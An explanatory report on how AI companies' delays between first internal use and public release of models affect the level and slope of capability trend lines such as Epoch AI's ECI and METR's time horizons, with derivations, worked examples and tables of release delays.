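# Whether unreleased AI models bias the slope of capability trends or only their level

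## How AI progress is charted and what the charts leave out

A capability trend is a chart of AI progress over time. An analyst scores each AI model, plots the scores against dates, and fits a line through the points. The line usually runs only through models that beat every earlier model, because a small, cheap model, even a recent one, is little evidence of how far the technology has advanced. Governments, companies and forecasters use these lines to judge how capable the best models are and how quickly they are improving.

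Most public charts plot each model at its release date. But AI companies finish their models, and often use them internally, before releasing them, so the most capable model on any given day may not yet be on the chart.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Single benchmarks make poor long-run charts because they tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The best models then score close to full marks, so the benchmark no longer shows further improvement. Two models also often have no benchmark in common. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper that Google DeepMind funded, introduced a statistical method for combining many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI applies the method to 41 benchmarks to produce the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI.

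The method rests on item response theory, which comes from educational testing. Suppose some pupils sit an easy exam, others sit a hard one, and a few sit both. The pupils who sat both show how much harder the second exam is, and with that knowledge an examiner can compare pupils who never faced the same question. In the ECI the models take the place of the pupils and the benchmarks take the place of the exams. Epoch AI estimates three quantities at once: a capability C for each model, a difficulty D for each benchmark, and a steepness α for each benchmark. They combine in one formula:

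expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's steepness, α, sets how fast the score rises with capability around that point, and is unrelated to the steepness of a trend over time. Epoch AI gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a low α of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with an α of 0.21, the same models should score 25% and 72%. ARC-AGI is therefore good for telling apart models near its difficulty, but of little use for those far above or below it.

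This calculation doesn't use release dates. A model gets the same score whether its developer released it immediately or held it back for a year, so a late release can introduce error only when someone plots the score against time.

The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. As Epoch AI explains, a slope in ECI points per year therefore means nothing by itself, while a change in slope does mean faster or slower progress. Scores also move a little whenever new results come in and Epoch AI refits the model. The record-setters from GPT-5 onwards, in a list that Epoch AI compiled in the summer of 2026, were these:

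| Model | Developer | Release date | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 7 October 2025 | 150.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 158.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 161.7 |
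| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 162.5 |

Epoch AI estimates the slope of this frontier at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Individual scores are less certain than they appear in the table. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8, a range equal to more than five months of progress at the current rate.

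GPT-6 Astra later took the lead on the index with a score of 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By November, as Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the successors of those two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, held the top two places. Hong also tried both models on Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the organisation's standard for an employee. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which covers models the company has not released.

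### The time horizon

The other widely used measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a falling S-shaped curve of success against task length, since models succeed often on short tasks and rarely on long ones. The 50% time horizon is the length at which that curve crosses 50%. For GPT-5 it was about 2 hours 17 minutes.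 This is the time the tasks take people, and models typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

On a logarithmic axis, where each step up is a doubling, the time horizons of successive record-setting models lie close to a straight line. Its slope is naturally expressed as a doubling time, which METR first estimated in 2025 at about seven months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that the figure had fallen to four months. The ECI gives a similar result. When Epoch AI launched the index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one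 doubling of the time horizon, so a rise of 14 points a year equals a doubling about every four months.

Estimates at the top of the scale are less certain. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite had few tasks long enough to test the model. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. It covers public models and adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where the work called for judgment. For example, AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful.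 A trend line drawn from automatically marked coding tasks does not measure that weakness, whether or not it includes every model.

### Level and slope

The level of a trend is the line's height at a given date. The slope is how fast the line rises, measured in points per year for the ECI and as a doubling time for the time horizon. Two charts can show the same slope but different levels, or the reverse.

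Forecasters care more about a trend's slope than its level because errors in slope grow over time. Suppose horizons double every four months and someone's estimates are all too low by a factor of two. Their forecast for any milestone is then four months late, however distant the milestone. But if they mistake the doubling time for seven months, they will predict that horizons grow about 35-fold over three years, when the actual growth is 512-fold.

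A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, shows how much the assumed growth rate matters within a single year. In January 2026 the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run rate of a little less than two doublings a year implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December, while doubling every four months would have implied 40. Cotra suspected that progress had recently sped up and guessed 24 hours. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the forecast much too conservative.

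The slope also seems easier to measure reliably than the level, at least for METR's chart. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. It could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

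Some decisions now depend directly on the slope. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" that depends on the rate of progress rather than on any particular level of capability. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that automation of that research is a plausible cause.

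A test for acceleration compares a trend's slope before and after a chosen date, called the breakpoint. The later slope divided by the earlier one is the slope ratio. Epoch AI found that growth in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) accelerated by 90%, a slope ratio of 1.9, with a breakpoint in April 2024. For METR's time horizon, it found a 40% acceleration, a ratio of 1.4, with a breakpoint in October 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. These ratios are close enough to a threshold of 2 that even a modest distortion of the slope could change a verdict.

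### From the end of training to general release

A model passes through several stages on its way to the public:

1. Training ends, and the developer has a finished model.
2. The developer's own staff begin to use it.
3. Outside testers examine it. A METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and a non-public model needs special access controls first.
4. Selected customers or partners get access, a limited release.
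5. Anyone can use it, which is general release.

These stages can overlap or happen in a different order. Staff can start using an early version while training continues. Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". Testing can also overlap with internal use. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model helped the company's engineers during prerelease testing to complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic offered the same underlying model in two forms: Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards and is available to everyone, and Mythos 5.2, which is for approved organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research.

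Public charts normally date each model by its release. According to Epoch AI, both its charts and METR's by default plot only models that scored strictly higher than all previous releases. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, even if it made the measurement earlier. It also warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, because it lacks the staff to test them all.

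Models generally appear on the charts when the public gets them, with some inconsistencies and exceptions. Epoch AI has dated the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March in one list and 9 April in another. One of its ECI tables includes a few old models that it labels unreleased, such as DeepMind's Chinchilla. METR's page has an entry for an early Mythos Preview, a model missing from Epoch AI's list of record-setters.

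The public frontier, P(t), is the highest score among models generally available at date t. The internal frontier, I(t), is the highest score among all models that exist at date t, released or not, so it can never be lower than P(t). The capability gap is I(t) − P(t). The release delay, L, is the time from a model's first internal use to its general release.

### Internal deployment

Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, including building further models. Definitions differ on whether the model must be unavailable to outsiders. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that develops it. They expect the most advanced systems to appear inside companies first, partly because AI researchers are the scarcest labour those companies could automate. Charnock,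 Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, include models that are also on sale, provided they do privileged tasks such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the systems on which the company trains its models.

The broader definition suits the study of trends better, because a model keeps helping its developer's researchers after its release. It also distinguishes between two kinds of unreleased model. A finished model that sits unused until launch is simply missing from the chart, while one used to write code for its successor's training run may also lead to an earlier successor, and so change the progress that the chart is meant to measure.

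At every date, a public chart leaves out whatever lies between P(t) and I(t). This omission could affect the trend line's level, its slope, or both. If it only makes the line too low, a forecaster who knows roughly how long companies hold their models can correct for it once and extrapolate as before. If it also makes the line too steep or too shallow, the error grows with every year of the forecast, and comparing slopes before and after a breakpoint may show an acceleration that did not happen or miss one that did.

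## Why a constant release delay changes the level and not the slope

Suppose every record-setting model becomes public exactly four months after its developer first uses it. The best public model today is then the best model any company had four months ago, so the public trend is the internal trend shifted four months later. If the internal trend is a straight line, the public trend is also a straight line, with the same slope but a lower level.

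### The derivation

Let the internal frontier be a straight line, where a is the score at the starting date and b is the slope in points per year:

I(t) = a + bt

Count a model as existing from its first internal use. With a fixed release delay L, the models that are public at date t are exactly those that existed at t − L. The best of them therefore has the score that the internal frontier had at t − L:

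P(t) = I(t − L) = a + b(t − L) = (a − bL) + bt

Both lines have slope b, but the public line is lower by bL. This capability gap is the same at every date because b and L are constant.

With a slope of 15 points a year, close to the ECI's recent 14, and a release delay of four months, the best internal model is 15 × 4/12 = 5 points ahead of the best public one. If the best public model scores 150 today, the best internal model scores 155. A four-month delay is realistic. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from mid-2026, Anthropic first deployed Claude Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and had still not released it to the public four months later.

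Suppose a forecaster wants to know when models will reach 170, which is 20 points above today's public level. The public frontier will reach it in 20/15 of a year, or 16 months. The internal frontier is only 15 points away and will reach it in 12 months. For a target of 200, the figures are 40 and 36 months. The difference is four months for both targets. A forecaster who assumes a two-month delay when the actual delay is four months will be off by two months on every forecast.

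Whether to subtract the release delay depends on the forecast. The uncorrected public line gives the right date for when ordinary customers can use a model that scores 170. The correction is needed for forecasts of what AI companies will have, such as when a developer will first be able to automate part of its own research.

### Exponential measures and the choice of scale

The time horizon grows by doubling, so its formula is different. If the internal time horizon starts at H and doubles every d months, then after t months:

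internal horizon = H × 2^(t/d)

public horizon = H × 2^((t − L)/d) = 2^(−L/d) × internal horizon

A constant delay divides the public horizon by a constant factor, 2^(L/d), where L is the delay and d is the doubling time. With a four-month delay and a four-month doubling time, the factor is 2. If the internal horizon is 16 hours today and the public one is 8, in four months they will be 32 and 16. Both will have doubled, so a chart of public models gives the correct doubling time. Measured in raw hours, however, the public slope is half the internal slope, because the public horizon gains 8 hours while the internal one gains 16.

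The factor by which a delay lowers the public time horizon depends on how fast horizons are growing. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, half METR's original estimate of seven. A four-month delay leaves the public horizon behind by a factor of 1.5 at the older rate and 2.2 at the newer one.

A constant delay leaves the slope unchanged only on a scale where the internal trend is a straight line. For time horizons, that is the logarithmic scale, where halving every value moves the whole line down by one doubling. This is why Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons before fitting trends to them.

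On a single benchmark, a constant delay can make the public and internal slopes differ. On the ECI's scale, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a steepness of 0.21. Suppose the internal frontier stands at 145.4 and the public frontier 5 points lower, and both rise by 15 points over the next year. The best internal score on ARC-AGI goes from 50% to 96%, a gain of 46 percentage points. The best public score goes from 26% to 89%, a gain of 63. Public models would appear to be improving about a third faster, even though the only difference is a constant delay. The internal score rises less because it is closer to the maximum of 100%.

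### What happens when the internal trend bends

The equation P(t) = I(t − L) holds for an internal curve of any shape, provided that the delay is fixed. The public curve is the internal curve moved to the right by L. Moving a straight line to the right has the same effect as moving it down, so the delay looks like a pure change of level. If the internal curve bends, the same bend appears in the public curve, later by L.

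In general, if models are released after a constant delay L, the public slope today equals the internal slope at a time L earlier. If the internal slope has changed since then, the public slope is out of date.

Suppose the internal slope doubles from 15 points a year to 30, with the delay still at four months:

| Months after the internal bend | Internal frontier | Public frontier | Capability gap | Public slope (points a year) |
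|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 155 | 150 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 160 | 152.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 165 | 155 | 10 | changes from 15 to 30 |
| 8 | 175 | 165 | 10 | 30 |
| 12 | 185 | 175 | 10 | 30 |

For four months after the internal slope doubles, the public chart keeps its old slope, which is now half the internal one. Then the public slope doubles too, and the two match again. The gap between them has doubled from 5 points to 10, even though the release delay has not changed.

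A forecaster who relied on the old 5-point gap would badly underestimate the internal frontier. Four months after the bend, the public frontier is at 155 and has been rising at 15 points a year. Adding 5 points gives an internal frontier of 160, and extrapolating for eight more months gives 170. The actual internal frontier at that date is 185. It's safer to express the correction as four months than as 5 points, because the bend doesn't change the delay. But from the delay, the forecaster knows only that today's internal score will be the public score in four months, and must still guess the slope to estimate that score.

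In practice the forecaster would need more than four months to detect the bend. A slope of 30 points a year adds only 1.25 points a month more than a slope of 15, and the margin of error on a single frontier model is about 3 points either way. The extra progress therefore doesn't exceed that margin until more than two months after models from the steeper trend start to come out.

The delay also affects tests for acceleration. An analyst who estimates the breakpoint from the data will place it four months late but will eventually find the correct slope ratio of 2. An analyst who fixes the breakpoint at the date of the internal bend, perhaps because a company began using a new research tool then, will get a lower ratio. Over the following year the public frontier rises by 25 points, against 15 in a normal year, so the ratio is about 1.7.

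The delay also affects how to date past accelerations. Epoch AI dates the acceleration in the public ECI to April 2024. If the leading companies were then holding their best models for about four months before release, the internal acceleration began around December 2023. The acceleration would be 90% in both the public and internal trends.

A slowdown would also show up late in public data. *METR Time Horizons* includes a slowdown scenario in which doubling times return to seven months by the end of 2026. On the ECI, if the internal slope fell back from 30 points a year to 15, the public frontier would keep rising at 30 for another four months, so public charts would overstate the current pace of progress. Over those months, the gap between the internal and public frontiers would shrink from 10 points to 5.

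A constant delay biases the slope for as long as capability keeps accelerating, whereas a single bend in the trend biases it only temporarily. For example, if the internal slope increases by 6 points a year every year and models are released four months late, the public slope is always 2 points a year too low, and the gap between internal and public capability widens by 2 points a year. Waiting for more data doesn't remove this bias.

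A doubled slope has a recent precedent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) puts Anthropic's recent progress on clearly specified tasks at about double the earlier rate.

The point that a gap can grow under a constant delay came up on the forum LessWrong in early 2025. In *The Game Board has been Flipped*, Lintz (2025) expected AI companies to share less and less of what they were building, and referred to a trend towards long periods of internal-only deployment. One commenter doubted that this trend existed and thought the periods had, if anything, become shorter. But the commenter added that the gap between the models inside and outside AI companies "could increase a lot" with no change in the calendar delay, if AI sped up AI progress. The commenter was pointing out that the gap depends on the rate of progress, b, as well as on the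 delay, L, which was Lintz's concern.

The distinction matters for policy because some people worry about the size of the gap. *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap makes it harder for society to understand the technology in time to react, and it recommends against delaying public release unless companies also slow development and internal deployment. Holding models back raises the delay L, so the gap bL grows if b is unchanged. Slowing development lowers b, which can offset the longer delay. For example, a company that held its models for eight months instead of four, but improved them half as fast, would have the same gap as before.

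### A constant delay and a constant score gap

A public chart can also fall below the internal frontier because the public gets a weaker model. A company might finish a large model, use it for its own work, and on the same day release a smaller version that costs less to run. If the public version always scores g points lower, then:

P(t) = I(t) − g

If public models trail internal ones by a constant amount of capability, the public curve is lower than the internal curve but not shifted later in time. The two curves have the same slope at every date, whatever their shape, and any bend appears in both at the same time.

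As long as the trend is straight, scores alone can't distinguish a constant release delay from a constant score gap. At 15 points a year, a four-month delay and a 5-point gap produce identical public charts. The two cases differ once the slope doubles. If the delay is constant, the public frontier stays four months behind and the gap grows to 10 points. If the score gap is constant instead, the lag shrinks to two months, because internal models now gain 5 points in that time. An outsider who sees public progress speed up therefore can't tell whether the internal frontier sped up that week or four months earlier without knowing why the two frontiers differ.

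Suppose capability scores rise in a straight line by 5 points every four months. If a company always waits four months and then releases a version that scores 2 points lower, the gap is 5 + 2 = 7 points, and the slope is still correct.

For time horizons, the equivalent of a constant score gap is a constant ratio, such as a public version that always manages tasks half as long as the internal version does. A constant difference in hours would distort the doubling time. If the public horizon is always 2 hours shorter, it triples from 2 hours to 6 while the internal horizon doubles from 4 hours to 8.

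Multiplying a delay by the slope does not always give the measured gap in scores. Epoch AI has measured both the delay and the score gap between open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and the best closed models. Since January 2026, the open-weight models have been behind by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. At 14 points a year, a four-month delay should produce a gap of less than 5 points. An earlier Epoch AI comparison found a lag of three months and about 7 points, which is an even worse match. The mismatch may arise because the two averages cover different moments. A lag counted on the day when an open-weight model catches up with an older closed one leaves out the wait for the next open-weight release, during which the score gap widens. These figures compare rival developers, so they don't directly measure how far internal models are ahead of public ones,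 but they suggest that anyone who reports the internal lead should measure it in both months and points.

### The assumptions

The claim that unreleased models affect only the level of a trend rests on four assumptions.

The first condition for an unchanged slope is that every record-setting model waits equally long before release, whichever company makes it. If delays get longer over the period of the chart, the trend line for released models is too shallow, and if they get shorter, it is too steep.

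The internal trend also has to be straight on the analyst's chosen scale, from one delay before the chart begins until the chart ends. This is doubtful, because when Epoch AI compared different curves on four measures of capability since 2023, a single straight line fit best for only one, an index based on WeirdML's machine-learning problems. For the other three, the best fit was separate lines for reasoning models and the rest, with a jump between them and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. A jump has a less lasting effect than a change of slope. If the internal frontier jumps by 6 points, the gap between it and the released frontier is 6 points wider until the new model comes out, and then returns to its old size. The trend may bend again, since Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop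 Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year.

Third, the released models must be either as capable as the internal ones or weaker by a constant amount. If a company removes more capability with each generation, or adds safeguards that block more of the benchmark's questions, the public trend will be flatter than the internal one even if every model is released after the same delay.

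Finally, the analyst must date every model by the same stage. If the intervals between the end of training, first internal use and general release are fixed, any of the three gives the same slope, but mixing them changes it. Suppose a developer first used two models two years apart and the later one scores 30 points higher, which is a slope of 15 points a year. If the analyst dates the earlier model by its first internal use and the later one by its release, four months after its own first use, the 30 points are spread over 28 months and the slope drops to 12.9 points a year.

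Outsiders often can't date the earlier stages precisely enough to check. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had trained Sonnet nine to twelve months earlier. Anthropic had released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024, and Amodei did not specify which one he meant. The LessWrong commenter worked through the combinations and calculated that the wait between training and release was two to nine months. At 15 points a year, that is a gap of 2.5 to 11 points.

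## What happens when the release delay grows or shrinks

A company may lengthen the release delay by adding safety tests before a launch, or shorten it by hurrying a model out. While the delay is changing, the public frontier moves at a different speed from the internal one, even if internal progress is steady.

### The formula for a changing delay

Let L(t) be the release delay of the best model that the public can use at date t. The public frontier then stands where the internal frontier stood L(t) earlier:

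P(t) = I(t − L(t))

The chain rule of calculus gives the slope:

P′(t) = I′(t − L(t)) × (1 − L′(t))

A prime marks a rate of change. P′(t) is the public slope today, and I′(t − L(t)) is the internal slope when the developer first used today's best public model. L′(t) is how fast the delay is changing, in months of delay per calendar month. If the delay is constant, L′ is zero and the public slope equals the earlier internal slope.

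The factor 1 − L′ is the number of months of internal progress that the public sees per calendar month. Suppose the best public model in January is one its developer first used four months earlier, in September. By the next January the delay has grown to seven months, so the best public model is one its developer first used in June. Twelve months have passed, but only nine months of internal progress separate the two models, so the public slope is 9/12, or 75%, of the internal one.

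For time horizons, the public doubling time is the internal doubling time divided by 1 − L′. If internal horizons double every four months and the delay grows by three months a year (L′ = 0.25), public horizons double every 5.3 months.

The formula dates each delay by the model's release, and dating it by first use gives a different answer. Suppose a developer starts using one model in January and releases it four months later, then starts using another the next January and releases it seven months later. The first uses are 12 months apart, but the releases, in May and in August of the following year, are 15 months apart. The public slope is therefore 12/15, or 80%, of the internal one.

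### Three examples

If the internal frontier rises by 15 points a year and the release delay grows from four months to seven over one year, the public slope falls to 15 × 0.75 = 11.25 points a year, and the capability gap widens from 5 points to 8.75. A forecaster who extrapolates the public trend from that year will expect a gain of 20 points to take 21 months instead of 16. If the delay then settles at seven months, the public slope returns to 15. Public progress will appear to speed up by a third, even though the internal rate stayed the same.

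A faster-growing delay can cancel a real acceleration. Suppose the internal slope doubles to 30 points a year. Just as the first models from the faster trend reach the public, the delay starts to grow by six months a year, so L′ is 0.5 and the public slope is 30 × 0.5 = 15, exactly what it was before:

| Months since the delay began to grow | Release delay | Internal frontier | Public frontier | Capability gap |
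|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 months | 160 | 150 | 10 |
| 6 | 7 months | 175 | 157.5 | 17.5 |
| 12 | 10 months | 190 | 165 | 25 |
| 24 | 16 months | 220 | 180 | 40 |

An outsider with only the public column would see two years of progress at the old rate. If the delay stopped growing after the first year, the public slope would then jump to 30, 16 months after the internal slope doubled.

A shrinking delay makes progress look faster than it is. If the delay falls from four months to one over a year, the public slope rises to 15 × 1.25 = 18.75. When the delay stops falling, the slope drops back to 15, and an analyst could mistake this for a 20% slowdown in progress.

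### Why a growing delay can distort more

The public can't use a model before its developer has it, so a release delay can't fall below zero. A company that has been holding models for four months can release at most four months of extra progress, and it can do so only once. If the delay is L at the start of a window of length W and the internal trend is straight, the public slope over that window exceeds the internal slope by at most this factor:

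1 + L/W

If a four-month release delay shrinks to zero while actual progress stays steady, released models appear to improve 1.33 times as fast as they would with a constant delay when measured over one year, and 1.11 times as fast over three years. Over three months the ratio is 2.33, so a burst of releases in a single quarter is weak evidence of faster progress.

Growing delays have no such ceiling. They can hide progress for as long as they keep growing, and a longer chart doesn't reduce the error. The only limit is that the delay can grow by at most one month per month, because P(t) can't fall. It grows that fast when companies release nothing better than the public already has, which keeps the public line flat however fast the internal frontier is rising.

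Shorter release delays alone could explain the fall in METR's doubling time for time horizons from seven months to four only if the delays had shrunk by nine months every year. At that rate, even a six-month delay would have run out after eight months. Epoch AI dates the start of the faster growth to October 2024, so the delay would have reached zero around June 2025.

The ECI's slope is 1.9 times as steep after the April 2024 breakpoint as before it. If 20 months of data follow the breakpoint and the release delay fell from six months to zero in that time, the later slope would be too steep by a factor of 1.3, and the true ratio would still be almost 1.5.

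But a slope ratio also depends on the slope before the breakpoint. If delays had grown by three months in the year before April 2024, and the earlier slope came from that year alone, that slope would be a quarter too low. Together the two errors would account for nearly all of the acceleration, leaving a true ratio of about 1.1. Confirming an acceleration therefore requires knowing how delays changed before the breakpoint, as well as the limit on a shrinking delay.

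### How long companies have held their models

The evidence on past delays is patchy, and sources measure the delay from different stages. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, cites OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 and reports that the model was available internally for six months before release. The delay was about seven months when measured from the end of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure of the model's safety.

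For many later models, the earliest public date is the day outside testers got access. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these dates from company and evaluator reports, with research by Claude Opus 4.6 and spot checks by hand. For o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, Epoch AI lists both the date OpenAI first published results and the later release date.

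| Model | Where the clock starts | Start | Release | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| GPT-4o | Outside testing of unfinished versions | Early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 2.5 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training | January to April 2024 | June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| o1-preview | Outside testing | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
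| o3 | First published results | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | Almost 4 months |
| GPT-5 | Outside testing | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Outside testing | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Outside testing | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside testing | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
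| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, selected organisations only | 6 weeks |
| Claude Fable 5 | First internal use of Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 3.5 months |
| GPT-5.5 | Outside testing | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 3 weeks |

Most of the apparent fall in the delay, from seven months to a few weeks, comes from the change of starting point. In the table, o3's delay starts in December 2024, but METR's evaluation took only about three weeks, or 15 days by OpenAI's account. An analyst who had only the testing period would have missed most of o3's delay. Testing periods partly reflect how early a company brings in outside testers, and they overlap with internal use. According to Pistillo, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 internally before releasing them, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5.

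The two entries for Anthropic's Mythos models need a different caution. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, appeared on 7 April, six weeks after employees got the first early version. Anthropic considered the model too risky to release to the public. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports.

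Anthropic describes Fable 5 as one of two configurations of a new model, so the 3.5 months in the table are the time until the public got a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, not Mythos Preview itself. That is the relevant figure for a capability chart if the two models score about equally. On some subjects the wait continued after June because, as Anthropic explained at the launch, Fable 5 passes certain queries to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. A benchmark made up largely of hacking tasks could show a longer delay than one made up of ordinary programming tasks.

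The figure for o3 is a minimum, since OpenAI must have had the model before it published the results, although the version it released in April may have differed. The delays measured from closest to first internal use are six months for GPT-4 and 3.5 months for the Mythos class. Taken at face value, these two figures show the delay falling by 2.5 months in the 39 months between March 2023 and June 2026. L′ would then be about −0.06, and the public slope would be about 6% too steep. Epoch AI's 14 points a year would correspond to an internal slope of just over 13.

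That is a small correction, but two models from different companies can't establish a trend. The delay for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could be anywhere from two to nine months, a range that fits a decline, a rise or no change. At most, the record supports a modest fall in the delay since GPT-4, with no sign of a sustained rise up to June 2026. If the delay could have grown or shrunk by up to three months a year, a public slope of 14 points could correspond to an internal slope anywhere from 11 to 19.

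Release dates alone don't narrow this range. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but a company could keep up that pace while holding every model for six months before release.

Any table of completed delays also omits models that are still waiting. If a company released three models after two months each and has held a fourth for eight months, the average completed delay is still two months. An increase in delays therefore appears in the table only after the delayed models are released.

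### Open-weight models as a comparison

The open-weight frontier trails the closed one much as the public frontier trails the internal one. Outsiders can't plot the internal frontier, but they can plot both open-weight and closed models, so analysts who wanted to correct open-weight progress for a constant lag could check whether the lag had been constant.

On the ECI, the lag between open-weight and closed models grew only slightly, from three months in Epoch AI's earlier estimate, which used data up to October 2025, to four since January 2026. If that extra month built up over about a year, L′ was 0.08 and open-weight models improved about 8% more slowly than closed ones. A forecaster could easily tolerate an error of that size.

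An analysis of 17 benchmarks found much larger changes. For each benchmark, the analysts measured the time from when a closed model first reached a given score to when an open-weight model reached the same score. They assigned each lag to the open-weight model's release date, as the formula does with L(t). For example, DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, reached several scores that OpenAI's o1-preview had first reached 4.3 months earlier.

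The lag was smallest around that time and has grown since. In 2026 open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks, but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The difference suggests that developers of open-weight models train on public test material or similar tasks, so the models' public scores overstate how far they have caught up. The lag on private benchmarks may be somewhat overstated too, because testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower scores.

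Suppose R1's 4.3 months is a fair estimate of the lag on private benchmarks in early 2025, and that the lag had grown to nine months about 16 months later. L′ would be about 0.3, meaning the lag grew by about 0.3 months per month, and open-weight models would have improved about 30% more slowly than closed ones on those benchmarks. An analyst who assumed a constant lag would have mistaken the open-weight slope for the closed one and missed nearly a third of the closed models' progress.

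The direction of the error would also have changed. The lag was shrinking before January 2025, so the open-weight line was steeper than the trend for closed models, and afterwards it was shallower. Comparing the open-weight slopes before and after that date would have made progress on closed models look slower than it was.

The size of the gap depends on the day it is measured. In the data behind Epoch AI's four-month estimate, DeepSeek's updated R1 of 28 May 2025 scored 5 points less than o3. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which was 6 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to almost 8 points. Measuring the change in the lag since May 2025 would therefore have given noticeably different results before and after that release.

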